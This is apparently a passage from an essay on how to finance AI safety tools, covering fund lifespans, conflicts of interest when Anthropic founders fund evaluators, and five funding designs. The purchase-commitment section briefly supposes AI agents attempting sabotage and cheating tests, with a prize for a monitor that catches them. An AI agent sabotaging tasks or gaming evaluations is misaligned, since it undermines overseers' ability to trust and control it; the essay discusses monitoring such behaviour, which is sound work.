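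Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, so a fund has to plan for both fast and slow progress. A long term is mainly useful if progress is slow, because products then last longer and laws have time to take effect. A fund could postpone the decision about its length by starting with a ten-year life, investing most of its money in the first three years, and letting its investors vote later on a five-year extension. That would give up some of the protection of a fixed twenty-year term, since investors might refuse the extension when the fund's companies still needed time.

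The second argument is that a longer fund life doesn't create customers. Motif FoodWorks and CubicPV's wafer factory would not have found enough customers with more time. Similarly, if a safety test mainly benefits the public, a developer has as little financial reason to buy it in year 18 as in year 3. Even Ralston, who runs the Safe AI Fund and has reason to stress what startups can do, accepts in *How profits can drive AI safety* that some problems need public investment and international cooperation.

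### Money from AI companies

The donors who could most easily pay for a fund like BEV are the founders of Anthropic. The company listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share, and the price closed at $88.91 on 20 November, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offer price, that comes to

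7 × 240 million × 80% × $83 ≈ $112 billion,

which matches the figure in Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Less than 1% of it would pay for a fund as large as BEV's first. Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund of its own.

These sums could change a lot before anyone spends them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the same pledges were worth only $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The pledges don't appear to be legally binding, and the founders may prefer to give to global health or other causes. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that spending charitable money well is hard.

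The money also creates conflicts of interest that BEV has mostly avoided. Mukesh Ambani's company refines oil, but BEV's cement and battery startups don't have to evaluate his refineries. An AI evaluator might have to report that an Anthropic model is too dangerous to release, which could lower the value of the shares that fund the evaluator's work.

Giving the shares to a charity doesn't fully solve this. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main donors to Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. If the non-profit still holds the shares, how much it can give away still depends on their price. Anthropic's founders also keep some power after they give shares away, because a special share held by their joint company carries 50.1% of most shareholder votes. Lichtenberg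 explains that a co-founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say in how to cast those votes.

Employees can face the same conflict. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns two months before he would have fully owned any shares. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

The conflict of interest could influence which groups get money even if no one acts in bad faith. Critics quoted by Transformer expect donors from AI companies to prefer work that makes the companies safer without slowing them down. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and wants AI development to stop, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests, though Coefficient Giving could have had other reasons. Transformer also has a conflict of interest because Coefficient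 Giving is its main funder, as the article discloses.

Evaluators have responded with different funding rules. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on donations from developers' staff when Transformer asked.

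METR's rule would presumably also exclude money that executives passed through a fund, so a fund that relied on Anthropic's founders could not support METR, one of the best-known evaluators. Any evaluator it did support would look less independent. The fund could more safely back work that doesn't judge AI developers, such as protective equipment against pandemics or software that defends hospitals from hackers.

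A few precautions would reduce the conflict for other kinds of work. Donors could sell their shares and give cash, and the fund could deny them any say in what it buys and any access to its companies' confidential reports. It could also cap contributions from any one AI company's founders and staff at, say, a fifth of its money. These precautions would not change the outlook that donors and evaluators share. Many people at Anthropic and at the groups that evaluate it know each other and think alike about AI, and billions more in funding from the same circle would make their outlook more influential.

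### Five ways to fund safety tools

No single design suits every safety tool. The matches in the table are inferences from how each design works, since most of these funds are too young to have a track record.

| Design | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long fund | Physical products that take years to develop | Slow to invest |
| Short fund that reinvests its gains | Agent monitoring, security and insurance | Leaves out work that has no buyer |
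| Grants | Tests for catastrophic risks, free public tools | Donors have to keep giving |
| Purchase commitment | A product with a measurable goal but no customers yet | A poor test rewards the wrong product |
| Mixed vehicle | Teams that could become a company or a charity | The two aims can conflict |

A long-lived fund like BEV makes sense for the minority of safety products that aren't software. Mike McCormick, who founded the AI safety investor Halcyon, says in The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick* that Halcyon works on stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs and vaccines against new viruses. Drugs and vaccines can take a decade to develop, and customers may appear only after an outbreak. Computer chips that could prove what an AI data centre is being used for would also need years of engineering and a manufacturer willing to make them. A fund for such companies could copy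 BEV's design with few changes.

**A short fund** could last the usual ten years, start investing as soon as it opens and reinvest the money from early sales in new companies. If it sells one company for 3.4 times its cost after five years and then does the same with a second, it has about 12 times its original stake after ten years. One company held for ten years needs the same return in the obsolescence table, so reinvesting doesn't raise returns by itself, but it lets the managers choose the second company with five more years of knowledge about which dangers are real.

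Ansari would welcome more founders who decide after 18 months that an idea won't work and return 60 or 70 cents of each dollar invested. A fund that got back $3.25 million of a $5 million investment could back another company while the problem still mattered. Ordinary investors might want that cash back, but donors who planned to give it away anyway should be willing to leave it in the fund.

**Grants** suit work that mainly benefits the public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that companies now spend far more than donors, so donors have turned to research and safeguards that companies won't take on. This work can be cheap. Apollo sought $1.4 million for its first year, and at that rate $10 million a year would support about seven teams. But non-profits lose staff to AI companies that pay much more, and a one-year grant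 gives a team little security. A five-year grant would give a team some of the time that a long-lived fund allows, without requiring it to find customers.

**A purchase commitment** guarantees a buyer before the product exists. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, proposes that new AI philanthropists make legally binding promises to pay for breakthroughs and set up a permanent institution to run these commitments. If nobody succeeds, the donors pay nothing. The think tank cites Covid vaccines as an example of a market that pays too little. Large manufacturing capacity was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, but buyers paid $6 to $40.

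Donors might promise $50 million to the first company whose monitor catches 95% of attempted sabotage by AI agents, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless tasks. A startup with a 20% chance of winning in three years has an expected prize of $10 million. If investors require a 15% annual return, that is worth about $6.6 million today, enough for an ordinary venture fund to back a small team.

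The donors would have to write the test very carefully, because companies will aim for whatever it measures, and a test written in 2027 may not cover the ways AI agents cheat in 2030. An independent panel could update the test each year, but companies would then have to trust the panel not to change the requirements just as they were about to meet them. A purchase commitment also works poorly for rare disasters, because nobody can count the ones a product has prevented.

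**A mixed vehicle** combines grants and investments. McCormick had been a partner at a large venture firm and came to see venture investment as a "really narrow tool" for a problem that also needed research and policy work. Halcyon started as a non-profit and later added a venture fund. In its first two years it helped start 16 organisations, which raised about $250 million, though that total doesn't measure how much they reduced any risk.

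Others have had similar ideas. Metaplanet, founded by the investor Jaan Tallinn, buys shares in companies and gives grants to projects that don't fit the venture model, according to *AI safety and entrepreneurship*. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that Mike Kubzansky, who has led the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, plans an investor network that would press for regulation and have its own fund for tools such as algorithm audits and deepfake detection. Regulation might create some of the demand that patient investors can't, although politicians may discount advice from people who would profit from it.

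Breakthrough Energy's Catalyst fund found it hard to combine gifts with investments, but it was trying to pay for enormous industrial plants. A vehicle that made both grants and investments in AI safety would make much smaller payments. It could give a team $500,000 to find out whether anyone wants its product, then decide between a further grant and an investment. The managers would be tempted to use charitable money to raise the value of their own shares. The vehicle could prevent this by ending all grants to a company as soon as the vehicle's venture fund invests in it.
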